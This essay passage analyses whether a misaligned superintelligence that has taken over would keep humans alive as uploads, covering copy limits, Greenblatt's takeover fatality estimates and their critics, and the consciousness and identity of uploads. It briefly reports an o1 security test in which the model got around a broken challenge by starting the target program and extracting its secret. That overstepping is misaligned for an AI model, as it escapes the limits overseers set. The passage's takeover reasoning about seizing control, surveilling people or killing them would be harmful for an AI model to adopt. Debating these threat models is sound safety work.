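Whether uploaded people could threaten a superintelligence depends on who controls the hardware. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, reach a similar conclusion about a world run by humans. They expect emulation to be comparatively safe if the owners of computing time can enforce their property rights, but to destabilise world politics if computing time is easy to steal. A superintelligence that designed its own chips and software should be able to protect them much better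 than any human company can. Nobody can prove its security would be perfect, but the uploads would have to outwit an agent that is better than they are at nearly everything.

Uploads on human-owned computers would threaten a superintelligence more than uploads on its own. A laboratory could upload one brilliant AI researcher, run a thousand fast copies and set them to work on a rival superintelligence. So a superintelligence that cares about its security has a reason to forbid uploading to anyone else's computers, but no comparable reason to forbid uploading to its own. If it did impose that ban, people could upload only to computers it controls.

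### How quickly copies use up a star

Even completely loyal uploads would be a problem if they could copy themselves freely, because repeated doubling would quickly use up any supply of energy. The table starts with one upload that uses 1,000 watts, the lower of the two main estimates of what an upload would need. Every upload makes one copy at each step.

| Doublings | Number of uploads | Power they need | What that compares with |
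|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 1 megawatt | One upload at the higher estimate |
| 33 | 8.6 billion | 8.6 terawatts | Less power than humanity uses now |
| 48 | 2.8 × 10<sup>14</sup> | 2.8 × 10<sup>17</sup> watts | More than all the sunlight that Earth intercepts |
| 78 | 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> watts | Three quarters of the Sun's output |
| 79 | 6 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 6 × 10<sup>26</sup> watts | More than the Sun's output |

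One upload becomes about 8 billion after 33 doublings. Roughly 45 more doublings would raise the population's power use from 8 terawatts to the Sun's entire output. At the higher estimate of a million watts per upload, they would reach that limit about ten doublings sooner.

Better hardware would not help for long, because computers a million times more efficient would allow only 20 more doublings of the population. Spreading to other stars would not help for long either. The speed of light limits how fast anyone can spread, so the volume of space within reach grows roughly with the cube of the time spent travelling, and a population that keeps doubling soon outgrows it.

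The time needed for 79 doublings depends on how fast somebody builds computers. Shulman says standard economic models suggest an economy of uploads might double every few weeks or less. At three weeks per doubling, the copies of one upload would need the whole Sun after about four and a half years. But uploads on a superintelligence's hardware can't start this growth by themselves, because each new copy needs a computer or a share of an existing one, and the superintelligence decides how many computers to build.

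Even a generous share of resources would run out if uploads kept copying themselves. Shulman and Bostrom discuss a possible future conflict between humans and digital minds that get far more well-being out of the same resources. They suggest giving 99.99% of all resources to the digital minds and 0.01% to humans, which would be nearly as good for each side as having everything. If a superintelligence gave its uploads 0.01% of the Sun's output, each of 8 billion people would have 5 terawatts, enough to run five billion uploads at the lower estimate. A person who wanted to live quietly could never use that much, but one who kept doubling their number of copies would use it all after 32 doublings.

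### The terms it would probably set

A superintelligence willing to host people would therefore probably give each person a fixed amount of computing power, which any copies would have to share. *3. Uploading* proposes a similar rule for politics, giving each original biological person one vote and one set of rights, however many copies that person makes. Shulman and Bostrom also suggest that people who copy themselves might have to share their voting power with the copies, to prevent anyone from winning an election by creating more voters.

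If copies share one allotment of computing power, they use no more of the host's resources, but they may have miserable lives. After ten doublings, each of the 1,024 copies could run at normal speed for about one day in every three years. Shulman and Bostrom compare this with a world in which people could pour garden debris into a machine and get a baby every few minutes. They expect societies would issue permits for children, or require parents to post a bond large enough to support each child. A host that cared about the copies would presumably limit their number directly, and the limit would have to include any children born in the virtual world.

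Hanson gives another reason to limit copies. When copying takes few resources, uploads who like making copies and will put up with a hard life soon outnumber everyone else, so the population's values change quickly. A host that was happy with the people it first admitted may be much less happy with the population fifty doublings later. A limit of one running copy per person, with a backup in case of accidents, would largely prevent this and would also prevent superorganisms.

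An allotment of computing power would not limit thinking for long if uploads could rewrite their own software. Sotala cites a report on a standard production-planning problem, which computers solved 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Better hardware accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for about 43,000. If uploads improved their own emulation that much, an allotment meant for one person could run 43,000 people, or one person at 43,000 times normal speed. So the host would probably want to limit speed and self-modification separately, presumably letting people learn the piano but not redesign their own cortex.

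In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) suggest a milder safeguard against bad changes, in which an earlier saved version of a mind reviews the effects of a change and approves or vetoes it. This would protect people from mistakes they no longer wanted to undo. But it wouldn't reassure a host worried about what the earlier version wanted, so the host would probably keep its own veto.

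A speed limit on uploads would protect people in bodies more than it protected the host, because they couldn't keep up with upheavals at digital speed and a superintelligence could. Bostrom and Shulman point out that if wars and revolutions happen as often as they have in history, but on digital time, anyone living at human speed would have to survive an implausible number of them. At a thousand times normal speed, an upheaval that comes once a century would come about every five weeks of ordinary time.

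A superintelligence hosting uploads would probably insist most firmly that they control no machinery in the outside world. With a single factory that could build more factories, they could make their own computers and start doubling in number without anyone's permission. Bostrom and Shulman warn that a society with access to unclaimed resources in space could quickly outgrow every society without it. The host would therefore have good reason to refuse people even one small spacecraft.

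People in a virtual world could still own as many imaginary factories and palaces as they liked. *3. Uploading* argues that this probably wouldn't satisfy everyone, because dictators want power over other people and don't give it up once they live in luxury. A host could keep such people apart from anyone they might dominate.

A person who wants to live comfortably for a few centuries would hardly notice most of these terms, but someone who hopes to become superhuman would lose nearly everything they wanted from uploading.

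Hanson, writing about a society of humans and uploads, would probably object to the arrangement. He argues that groups rarely revolt when they are well integrated into a society and that segregated groups often do, so he advises against banishing uploads to space or treating them as property. In his example, short people don't kill all the tall people in the night, partly because some of their best friends are tall and partly because another group, such as blonds, might be killed next. His advice is sensible for groups of roughly equal strength, but the second reason doesn't apply to a superintelligence, which doesn't need other groups to protect it. It could keep uploads segregated and resentful without much danger to itself, though a host that wanted them to be happy would have reason to follow Hanson's advice.

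### Are people in bodies more dangerous?

If humans built the superintelligence, they might build another with different goals. Biological humans have chip factories, power stations and laboratories, while uploads running on the superintelligence's hardware would have only what it gave them. A superintelligence that forbade uploads out of fear, but left the chip factories in human hands, would therefore leave the greater threat in place.

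If safety were all the superintelligence wanted, it would be safer storing scans of people without running them, or killing everyone without making scans, than running everyone as uploads. Safety alone therefore wouldn't give it a reason to choose uploading everyone, including people who would rather stay in their bodies.

The superintelligence could also just watch people. A rival superintelligence would presumably need advanced chips and a lot of electricity, both of which are hard to hide. The superintelligence could build controls into every computer and robot, keep small drones near anyone who might try something dangerous, and otherwise let people live as they pleased. Even if it assigned a thousand artificial watchers to each of 8 billion humans, with each watcher using as much power as an upload at the lower estimate, this would take 8,000 terawatts, or 2 × 10<sup>-11</sup> of the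 Sun's output. Watching uploads should take even less, because the host can inspect their computers directly.

Watching people in their bodies takes so few resources that security is a weak reason to force them to upload. It is an equally weak reason to forbid uploading.

The watching would have to work for billions of years, and in that time a rare genius might find a way to build an AI that the watchers had never thought to look for. But the watchers would have just as long to improve, with far more resources.

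A better objection is that an indifferent agent gains nothing by watching people. Even if watching them takes few resources, killing everyone might take fewer, and then even a tiny threat could give the agent enough reason to kill them. That people are easy to guard against only helps them if the agent has some other reason to keep them alive.

People would also be more dangerous to a new superintelligence. It might not yet have the drones or the energy to watch everyone, and humans might still be able to switch it off or help a competing AI. It could then have a strong reason to stop human laboratories from running uploads. It would have little reason to refuse to host people later, because by the time it could scan billions of brains, it would almost certainly have the resources to watch them.

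## Whether slight concern for humans would be enough

A superintelligence could power and guard uploaded people with a tiny share of its resources, but it would have little reason to run them if it had no concern for people. People facing a misaligned superintelligence would therefore have to hope that it cared about them a little, even if it wanted other things far more. Greenblatt and his critics broadly agree that sparing people would take a very small share of the resources it could reach. They disagree about what slight concern would lead it to do, and about how likely it is to have any.

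### A billionaire and 77 dollars

Some supporters of rapid AI development argue that superintelligences will leave the Earth alone because the solar system is so big. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), Yudkowsky answered them by comparing the Earth's sunlight to a tiny share of a billionaire's fortune. The Earth receives about 4.5 × 10<sup>-10</sup> of the Sun's light. The same share of the $170 billion fortune of Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods magnate, is about $77, and Arnault will not send a stranger $77 just because he would hardly miss it. An agent that lets sunlight reach the Earth gets slightly less energy than one that collects all of it, and it has no reason to accept that loss unless it cares about something that lives on Earth.

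People couldn't count on buying the sunlight either. Economists since David Ricardo have known that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. In Yudkowsky's example, Freedonia needs 6 hours of labour to make 10 hot dogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns, while Sylvania needs 10 hours for either batch. If each wants 30 hot dogs and 30 buns, they need 26 and 50 hours on their own, but only 25 and 45 if Freedonia trades buns for hot dogs. The calculation assumes that both countries go on existing, and it doesn't show that Sylvania's products are worth more to Freedonia than Sylvania's land. An agent that could take the Earth's sunlight would compare its value with the value of whatever people could make from it. After cars arrived, many horses were sent to glue factories because their work was no longer worth the cost of keeping them.

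An easygoing superintelligence might be content with a few gigawatts, but Yudkowsky doubts that companies would stop at building one. They want to sell systems that solve hard problems, and training them to do so rewards persistence. In a security test of o1, then OpenAI's latest model, the program that o1 was supposed to break into had failed to start. The model found a way to start the program and make it output the secret. Even a lazy superintelligence might build an energetic one to save itself work.

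Yudkowsky uses the Arnault comparison to refute only one step, from the size of the solar system to the safety of the Earth, though the title suggests a broader claim. Arnault could spend $77 on a cookie if he wanted to, and Yudkowsky says that whether he does depends almost entirely on whether he wants to, and very little on his $170 billion. He adds that an AI that did care wouldn't need a large solar system, because 8 billion human bodies run on about 800 gigawatts, a small fraction of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Wealth does seem to matter little if an AI cares a lot, but it matters much more if the AI cares very slightly, because a richer agent can spare people by giving up a smaller share of what it has.

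### What a slightly concerned agent would pay

*Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* considers an AI that cares slightly about humans. Greenblatt thinks that sparing the Earth would take less than a billionth of the resources the AI could reach, and that uploading humans would take perhaps a trillionth. He therefore argues that an extremely weak motive could stop it from killing everyone as a by-product of its industrial expansion.

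One commenter thought he had jumped from the AI caring slightly about humans to the AI giving them a small percentage of its resources. If preserving the Earth takes a billionth of the reachable galaxies, the AI may still be giving up a whole galaxy of a hundred billion stars. The commenter values peaches at $5 and apples at $0.05, and so buys only peaches rather than filling 1% of the pantry with apples.

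Suppose an agent wants to make this total as large as possible:

total = *S* + *kP*

*S* is the number of stars the agent uses for its main project, *P* is the number it gives to people, and *k* is how much it values a star given to people relative to a star of its own. For the shopper, *k* is 0.01. Each star the agent gives away lowers the total by 1 − *k*, so if *k* is below 1, it gives people nothing, however many stars it has.

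Greenblatt calls this a slight preference and means something else by slight caring, namely a willingness to spend a small share of one's resources. An agent that cares in his sense could have this total:

total = *S*/*T* + *wH*

A superintelligence that cares slightly about humans might score an outcome by the share of reachable stars it gets, plus a weight *w* if people survive. If sparing people takes a share *c* of the stars, it scores 1 by killing them and 1 − *c* + *w* by sparing them, so it spares them whenever *w* is greater than *c*. On Greenblatt's figures, a weight of a trillionth would be enough for it to upload people, and a billionth would be enough for it to leave Earth intact.

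But an agent that could spare the resources to leave the Earth intact might still choose uploads. If it counts uploaded people as survivors and cares only about their survival, uploading everyone already sets *H* to 1, so it has no reason to use more resources. It would need some concern for how people want to live to provide shelters or a habitable planet instead.

The weight *w* is a share of everything the agent can reach. It could instead give people's survival a fixed value, equal to that of *v* stars:

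total = *S* + *vH*

In a universe of known size, the last two formulas lead to the same choices when *w* equals *v*/*T*. They differ if the agent discovers that it can reach ten times as many stars as it thought. An agent with a fixed *w* would then sacrifice up to ten times as many stars to save people, while an agent with a fixed *v* would sacrifice no more than before, which is now a tenth as large a share of the total.

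A reader's comment on the Redwood Research copy of *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* gives numbers for an agent with a fixed *v*. The agent loses 1 unit for each person it kills and gains 1,000 units for each star it can use. Killing 8 billion people is as bad for it as losing 8 million stars, and the reader supposes it would slow its expansion to avoid killing them. It wouldn't slow down much. If it can reach 10<sup>22</sup> stars, in the middle of Ord's range, then 8 million stars are 8 × 10<sup>-16</sup> of the total, and at Ord's rate of loss the AI would lose that many by starting about two minutes late.

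An AI that cared only slightly about humans would not wait two days to scan everybody. But it would gladly give uploads the whole Sun, since that is only one star, so people could still survive if it found a way to scan them without delaying anything else.

The commenter with the peaches suspected that Greenblatt was relying on diminishing returns, meaning that each extra galaxy is worth less to the AI than the one before. Greenblatt denied it, and the formula with *w* doesn't depend on diminishing returns, though they would help. An agent that maximises ln *S* + *w* ln *P*, where ln is the natural logarithm, always gives people a share of about *w*. If *w* is a trillionth, people get a trillionth of the agent's stars whether it has one galaxy or 20 billion.

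### Would an AI care in the right way?

Greenblatt accepts that an AI that cared only about the final arrangement of matter would not spare humans, since it would have no reason to favour them for having used the matter first. But he thinks a mind can also care about how it treats those who are already alive. He says even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain another galaxy, or kill aliens for their resources when sparing them would mean giving up so little.

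Another commenter called it "absolutely bonkers" to expect a superintelligence to share the human habit of ignoring scale, since a mind with that habit would be much less capable in general. This is a good objection to the idea that an AI would give away a billionth only because a billionth sounds small. It works less well against the idea that an AI would refuse to kill, since a person who won't murder a stranger for a billion dollars may understand exactly how much that money could buy.

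The human example is also less clear than Greenblatt suggests. A third commenter imagined a planet of conscious beings who want above all to build a machine that turns them all, including their children, into paperclips. The commenter expected many humans to demand that they be stopped by force, even against their wishes. If so, even people who care about weaker minds respect their wishes only up to a point, and a superintelligence might object to uploading as those people would object to the paperclip machine.

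Yudkowsky and Soares think concern for people has to be of exactly the right kind. In *Won’t AIs care at least a little about humans?*, from the online companion to their book, they suppose for the sake of argument that an AI picks up millions or billions of preferences, one of which is that free people should get what they want. Its other preferences would probably interfere. Humans like to preserve nature, but they might eliminate the mosquitoes that kill children and the parasites that cause agony if they could. An AI that liked to preserve humans might likewise want to change them. Uploads would be especially vulnerable, because the AI running them could edit them directly.

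The preference could also take many forms. An AI might grant any wish that took little energy, including the first wish that everyone die. It might count nearly all animals as people and build a paradise for nematode worms, the most numerous animals. In the example closest to uploading, it digitises everyone's brain to save matter, puts the uploads in a simulated environment and leaves them alone. The first people to master the environment then rule it as dictators until the stars die out. Yudkowsky and Soares offer these as illustrations and expect something much stranger, if an AI cares at all.

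A host with a slight concern for people could presumably easily prevent a dictatorship among its uploads. The example is still useful because *H* in the formula is 1 in that world too. An agent can use all the resources needed to keep everyone alive and still give them terrible lives.

A superintelligence might also satisfy its concern for humans with something that isn't a person. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares notes that horses outlasted their economic usefulness because some people enjoy having them. For humans to survive for the same reason, an AI would have to enjoy having them around more than any puppets it could build from the same atoms. A commenter on Greenblatt's notes made a similar point about pets, saying that a plush toy can satisfy some of the wish for an animal. The reader on the Redwood site expects that an AI whose goals involved humans would nearly always run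 crude simulated ones that praise its work all day.

Greenblatt partly answers this by arguing that an AI with odd plans for the Earth can move the people out first with few extra resources. He also thinks that strange preferences about people themselves are unlikely to last, because an AI that reflected on those preferences would probably want something less specific than a particular state for the humans who happen to be alive. But the concern he hopes for is also about the humans who happen to be alive, so reflection might weaken that too.

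### Greenblatt's guesses

Greenblatt's (2025) probabilities all assume that misaligned AIs have seized effectively all power. He gives an 85% chance that they have at least a slight motive to keep people alive, whether from their own preferences or from trade, and a 20% chance that a slight motive isn't enough. Together these give a roughly 70% chance (0.85 × 0.8) that such a motive exists and is enough. He also gives a 30% chance of a much stronger motive, with the AIs willing to devote over a thousandth of their resources to keeping people alive. Since a motive that strong would overcome most obstacles, he lowers the chance that the motive isn't enough from 20% to about 15%.

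That covers only deaths from industrial expansion. He adds two other causes.

| Cause | Chance of extinction | Deaths including extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | 25% chance that a large fraction of people die |
| A wish to kill people or change them drastically | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths |
| The takeover itself | 5%, if expansion does not cause extinction | About 25% of people on average, on the same condition |

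Together these give about a 25% chance of extinction. If humanity survives, he expects 35% of people to die on average, so the overall expected death toll is about half of everyone alive (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 0.51). This average combines cases in which nearly everyone dies with cases in which few people do.

The figures also don't show how many people would be uploaded. Greenblatt counts an upload as a death only if the person doesn't consent and would still reject it on reflection. The half who survive could therefore include billions of uploads, and the half who die could include people running in a virtual world who object to it. He agrees with a commenter that a paused upload who never runs again is dead. But he expects an AI with any motive to run uploads to do so, because running some of them takes so few resources on a cosmic scale. An AI that was keeping people only to trade them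 later might have no such motive until it found a buyer.

When a commenter asked where the slight concern for humans would come from, Greenblatt answered "Maybe 60% trade, 40% intrinsic", but said he didn't really know. He later gave a 35% chance that AIs would intrinsically care enough to spend more than one part in 10 billion of their resources on keeping people alive. He gave a 75% chance that trade would give them a reason to spend that much, assuming that they care about trade with agents they can't contact and that nobody offers them more for some other outcome.

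If those assumptions held and the two motives were independent, the chance of at least one would be 84%, almost the same as his original 85%. But he says they are correlated, because both become less likely if powerful minds are rarely kind. For anyone who thinks such trade is hopeless, the chance is 35%, or 28% if there is a one-in-five chance that a slight motive fails. For uploads alone the chance should be somewhat higher, since one part in 10 billion is a hundred times what he thinks uploads would need.

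Greenblatt's critics give much lower figures. A reader on the Redwood site puts the chance of even a little concern at no more than 10–15%, nearly all of it from possible dealings with aliens and about 1% from preferences that the AI learned in training. The reader argues that developers who could give an AI genuine concern for humans would probably have been able to prevent the takeover. This assumes that concern comes only from successful alignment work, whereas Greenblatt expects a little of it to appear by default, with no more effort than companies make for commercial reasons.

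Another commenter puts the chance that an AI would be nice enough at 25% at most, and thinks trade is very unlikely to leave people with lives they would want. The commenter argues that some buyers might prefer a pristine copy in storage to a society that has developed for millions of years in poor conditions, while others might want humans for a zoo. On this view, an AI that doesn't yet know who the buyers are would do best to upload people, because it could offer uploads to nearly all of them and rebuild the solar system later if somebody asked. Greenblatt replied that it would be surprising if the highest bidder wanted to do something to people that those people consider as bad as death.

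In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, Yudkowsky and Soares call it "overwhelmingly more likely" that AI kills everyone, but they give no percentage. They say their book's title isn't a claim of certainty and compare it to shouting "You'll die!" at a friend who is about to drink poison. Greenblatt thinks a takeover would probably make the future much less good even if everyone survived.

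No observation shows whether 35% or 1% is closer to the truth. Humans are the only minds known to spend resources on weaker creatures that can do nothing for them. This shows that such concern can arise, but one example is weak evidence of how often it would.

### What could outweigh it

An impatient AI would have to care much more about humans to spare them than a patient one would. Suppose an AI values everything 5% less for each year it has to wait, as a human investor might. Pausing for two days to upload people would lose it about 0.03% of everything it wants, while a patient AI would lose about a trillionth. The impatient AI would therefore have to care nearly 300 million times as much to pause. Greenblatt points out that most kinds of impatience also make a takeover less likely, since an impatient AI values distant rewards less and has more reason to accept a deal from humans now.

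Rivalry between several superintelligences can also make slight concern insufficient, because an AI that pauses its expansion may lose the race to its rivals, even if the delay itself would put very few galaxies out of its reach. They could agree to pause together, but one that cared nothing for people would want something in return. If even one refused and expanded at full speed, its factories could make the Earth uninhabitable.

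In that situation, uploads would be easier to protect than bodies. A single concerned AI can't keep the air breathable while its rivals boil the oceans, but it could collect people, scan them and run them on its own computers. Having several AIs also makes it more likely that at least one cares enough to do this. If five AIs each had an independent 35% chance of caring enough, the chance that at least one did would be 88%. AIs trained by similar methods would probably resemble one another, which would lower that figure.

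Many other slight concerns can also outweigh a slight concern for humans. Yudkowsky notes that if Arnault spent $77 each on things chosen at random, he would run out of money before he reached three billion of them, and there are many more things than that he could spend it on. An AI could have a little sympathy for people, whales, chimpanzees, old buildings and unusual minerals. If it wanted to protect other animals as well as humans, it would need to preserve whole ecosystems, which would take far more resources than uploading 8 billion people.

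A superintelligence that cared slightly about humans might also never get around to helping them. Greenblatt observes that people and organisations are bad at carrying out very small priorities unrelated to the rest of what they do, but he thinks an AI probably wouldn't be. The commenter with the peaches described a model that chooses somewhat at random, usually picking the option it ranks highest. If it chooses only once, it might pick a preserved Earth one time in ten. If preserving the Earth takes ten steps and the model chooses afresh at each, it would finish about once in 10 billion attempts. A superintelligence should be better at keeping to a plan, though uploading everybody would take many steps.

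### Could uploads keep their place?

Even if a superintelligence agreed to host people, the uploads might not survive. *Pigs in Cyberspace* (Moravec, 1992) describes a distant future in which machines have turned most of the inhabited universe into a computer network. Artificial minds live there alongside uploaded humans, and all of them trade discoveries and services for the memory and computing time they need. Those that don't earn as much as they use shrink and disappear, or merge with others.

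Moravec expects uploaded humans to do badly because they would be slow and clumsy compared with artificial minds. He estimates that a mind equivalent to a human brain would fit into 10<sup>15</sup> bits, but that a simulated body and its surroundings would take a thousand times as much storage. An artificial mind could do without these, but a human would need them to stay sane, since people in sensory deprivation tanks begin to hallucinate after about twelve hours. A human in the network would also need a program to present other minds as animals or demons, data as books or treasure chests, and accounts as gold coins, and would then use more computing to turn these pictures back into ideas.

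A few people might make a living by selling distinctively human art. The others would be under pressure to economise. They could first give up their simulated bodies and the parts of their minds that interpret the senses, keeping only the details they notice. Next they might replace some of their thought processes with better ones bought from the AIs. Moravec thinks the resulting mind could be wonderfully clear but would no longer be human.

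Moravec calculates that a single solar system could hold 10<sup>30</sup> cities of a million people each if every hundred atoms stored one bit. In his scenario, uploads still disappear, because they have to compete for room however much there is.

The argument therefore applies mainly to uploads who have to earn their computing. A host with no serious rivals could give each person a fixed allotment for free. Even a host with rivals would lose little by doing this once it was rich. If it devoted a trillionth of its resources to uploads, then after its economy had doubled a thousand times it would be less than a billionth behind a competitor that used none of its resources this way.

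Competition would be hardest on uploads near the beginning. Even at the lower estimate, running everyone would take a large part of the power humanity now uses. An AI with an economy no bigger than today's couldn't both support them and keep up with its rivals. It could pause everyone until its economy had grown, and if it still wanted to restart them then, they wouldn't notice the gap.

A superintelligence that cared slightly about the people it hosted might also save resources itself in some of the ways Moravec describes. It could simplify their bodies, their surroundings and eventually parts of their minds, as long as it still counted them as people.

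## Whether an upload would be conscious and the same person

A benevolent superintelligence might refuse to upload people who asked it for a longer life, because it could kill them by doing so. If the scan destroyed the brain, the person would have died if the upload felt nothing, even if it talked like them, or if it had feelings but was someone new.

Consciousness and identity are separate problems, since your identical twin is conscious without being you. A superintelligence could learn a lot about consciousness by studying brains and computers, but there may be nothing to discover about identity.

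### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

In *Mind Uploading*, Chalmers (2014) argues that a good enough upload would be conscious. He leans towards functionalism, the view that consciousness depends on how the parts of a system affect one another and not on what they are made of. He admits that nobody knows how silicon could be conscious, but points out that the same is true of neurons.

His main argument uses gradual replacement. Suppose a woman's neurons are gradually replaced with artificial parts that respond to every input exactly as the old neurons did. Her remaining neurons receive the same signals as before, so she behaves as she always has. At the end her whole brain is artificial. Either her consciousness disappeared suddenly, or it faded, or it is still there.

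If her consciousness disappeared suddenly, one particular replacement ended it. Chalmers divides that replacement into ten smaller ones. Her consciousness then either fades over the ten steps or ends at one of them. If it ends at one, he can divide that step again, and keep dividing until replacing a single neuron, or a piece of one, makes the difference between a full mental life and none. He finds this extremely unlikely.

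If her consciousness faded, she would at some stage see only in black and white while still naming every colour correctly and insisting that nothing had changed. She would be conscious but badly wrong about her own experience. Chalmers finds this implausible too, so he concludes that she would stay conscious throughout.

The most disputed step is the assumption that artificial parts could replace neurons perfectly. Even if they could, the woman's saying that she felt fine would not show that she did, because the replacements would make her say so either way. The argument therefore relies on how strange it would be for a mind to be so mistaken about itself, and some people will find that less strange than a conscious computer. Chalmers expects most people to stop doubting once their friends have had partial replacements and seem normal. He is probably right, but a superintelligence would want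 a better reason to believe that uploads are conscious.

### Objections from biology

The philosopher John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese, sitting in a room with a rulebook for manipulating Chinese characters. People pass in questions, and he follows the rules to produce sensible answers without understanding a word. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding. A related objection is that a simulated storm doesn't get the computer wet, so we shouldn't expect a simulated brain to produce real experience.

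Chalmers replies that only some properties survive simulation. A simulated rainstorm is not wet, but a simulated computer is a computer. We therefore can't tell from the comparison with storms whether consciousness would survive simulation.

Kanai and Ma develop this reply in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026). They argue that if consciousness depends on a system's internal causal organisation, then anything that physically has the same organisation is conscious in the same way, even if people call it a simulation. They don't claim to have proved that consciousness does depend on this organisation, or that every brain simulation would have it. In their view, behaving like the original is not enough, because a gigantic table that listed the right response to every possible series of inputs would behave like a brain but have a different internal organisation.

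If a host replaced emulated circuits with shorter code to save energy, it might therefore remove the organisation that made an upload conscious. The upload's friends would not notice the loss, and the upload itself would not report it.

In *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth says the gradual replacement argument fails at the start because no silicon part could replace a neuron perfectly. Some neurons apparently fire to clear waste products of their own metabolism. Silicon has no such metabolism, so Seth concludes that only another living neuron could replace a neuron perfectly.

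His example doesn't quite show this, because an emulation could include the neuron's metabolism, calculate when the extra signals would occur and send them to the neighbouring cells. Chalmers allows for this, since he includes any parts smaller than a neuron that turn out to matter. The example does suggest that very simple neuron models leave out something relevant. If an emulation had to follow the chemistry inside every cell, it might need the enormous computing power that Sandberg and Bostrom estimated for models of protein complexes, and hosting people would no longer be easy.

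Seth also raises an objection about time. A program performs the same computation whether its steps are a microsecond or a million years apart. But a living cell has to keep resisting decay, and experience seems to flow rather than jump from state to state. If experience depends on continuous physical activity, an upload might not be conscious no matter how fast it runs.

Anil Seth is open to consciousness in artificial systems that are "in some relevant sense alive", according to the commentary *On Anil Seth's "Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism"*. A superintelligence that agreed with him could try to grow new brain tissue for people instead of building computers for them.

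### Would the wiring of the computer matter?

Integrated information theory is another reason to doubt that a digital upload would be conscious. The theory assigns each physical system a number, Φ (phi), based on how its parts causally affect one another. Under this theory, consciousness depends on the physical hardware, not the program it runs. In *Consciousness* (2014), the neuroscientists Giulio Tononi and Christof Koch conclude that a digital computer running a faithful simulation of a human brain "would experience next to nothing". *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) reports that they apply this even to a simulation of every neuron and synapse.

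*On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025), a paper by supporters of the theory, describes a model of a standard computer simulating a simple, highly interconnected system. The computer reproduces what the system does, but its physical parts affect one another in a fundamentally different pattern. According to the theory, the computer and the system therefore differ in both the amount and the kind of experience they have.

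Chalmers has asked why an ordinary computer couldn't be conscious even on integrated information theory. As *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) explains his question, the theory considers every possible subsystem and picks those with the highest Φ, its measure of consciousness, so some part of a computer should presumably score above zero. But a score slightly above zero would be little comfort to someone who had given up a human life to be uploaded.

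If integrated information theory is right, a superintelligence could still try to host people on different hardware, with a physical artificial neuron for each real one and the same connections between them. The details of gradual replacement would then matter a great deal. Chalmers describes one version in which silicon circuits take the place of the neurons, and another in which small devices send the neurons' work by radio to a computer. He treats the two alike in his argument, but under integrated information theory, presumably only the first could preserve consciousness.

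Talking to an upload could not show whether it is conscious. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022) accepts that an unconscious system could behave in any way that a conscious one can. *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* therefore proposes judging rival theories by how well they explain consciousness in humans.

### Two stronger rejections

In *Position*, a January 2026 paper, Bekkers and Ciaunica call mind uploading "incoherent". As idealists, they think consciousness is fundamental and matter is how it appears from outside. In their version of idealism, an individual mind always appears as a living body that keeps producing and repairing itself. A computer doesn't do this, so they conclude that it has no mind, however well it imitates one.

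They predict that gradual replacement would cause depersonalisation, in which a patient's thoughts feel more and more mechanical until only a "speaking automaton" remains. As a rough parallel, they point to amputees, 90–98% of whom feel a phantom limb. One user of an artificial limb compared it to "fitting a dead thing to your live body".

The parallel with an artificial limb is weak because the limb doesn't send the brain the same signals as the original, so its user can notice the difference and say so. In the thought experiment every signal is the same, so a patient would complain that her thoughts felt foreign only if the replacements were imperfect. Bekkers and Ciaunica say that a report of no change after full replacement would be evidence against their view. But they also expect the finished machine to imitate conscious behaviour flawlessly, in which case it would report no change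 even if they were right.

The philosopher Susan Schneider told Nautilus that uploading would be "suicide", because the upload wouldn't be conscious and wouldn't be you. Later in the interview she was more cautious, saying it is too early to tell whether machines can be conscious and that brain chips might help us find out. Her view is a good reason not to scan anyone before experimenting with brain chips, but it doesn't show what the results would be.

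### Is it the same person?

An upload could be conscious and exactly like someone without being that person. Chalmers imagines a molecule-for-molecule twin of himself. If someone killed him and spared the twin, he would still be dead, and the twin's survival would be only a small consolation.

On psychological theories of identity, a person survives through the right kind of continuity of memory, character and thought. These theories usually allow someone to survive as an upload. On biological theories, a person survives only if their living brain or body does, so destructive uploading is death. In a 2009 survey of 931 professional philosophers that Chalmers cites, 34% favoured a psychological view and 17% a biological one. When asked about a machine that destroys a person and builds an exact copy from new matter, 38% leaned towards calling this survival and 31% death. The survey didn't ask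 about uploading.

Duplication raises a difficulty for anyone who hopes to survive by uploading. Suppose a scanner copies Dave's mind without harming him. BioDave gets up from the chair, and DigiDave wakes in a virtual world with the same memories. Most people would say that BioDave is Dave and still owns Dave's house. But if DigiDave isn't Dave while BioDave is alive, it is hard to see how destroying BioDave could make DigiDave into Dave.

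Some philosophers accept a closest-continuer theory, on which Dave survives as whoever is most closely related to him afterwards. That is BioDave, the biological original, if he still exists, and DigiDave, the upload, if he doesn't. Whether DigiDave is Dave then depends on what happened to somebody else. If both were Dave, they would have to be the same person, even though one might be having lunch while the other slept.

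Derek Parfit thought that psychological connections, rather than identity, are what matter in survival. When one person divides into two, neither can be identical to the original, but both can have these connections. On this view, Dave has what matters in survival whether or not his upload, DigiDave, is strictly the same person, so destructive uploading is much less frightening. But the view wouldn't help a superintelligence decide who should get Dave's property.

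Chalmers also gives an optimistic argument. He imagines replacing 1% of Dave's brain each month with equivalent circuits. It seems very unlikely that any single month's operation would kill Dave, so the wholly artificial Dave after 100 months should still be Dave. If so, it is hard to say why the same process shouldn't work over a few hours, a few seconds, or all at once.

Weber (2025), in *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading*, thinks the speed of replacement does matter. A tree or a car can survive having its parts replaced one by one, but not all at once. He explains this by the object's influence on its own future. Once new parts have worked alongside the old ones for a while, they become part of the object and contribute to that influence. In his example, an object has 100 parts, and each new part takes three units of time to settle in. If one part is replaced per unit of time, 97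 of the 100 parts are settled at any moment after the start. At ten replacements per unit, only 70 are. If every part is replaced at once, no settled parts remain.

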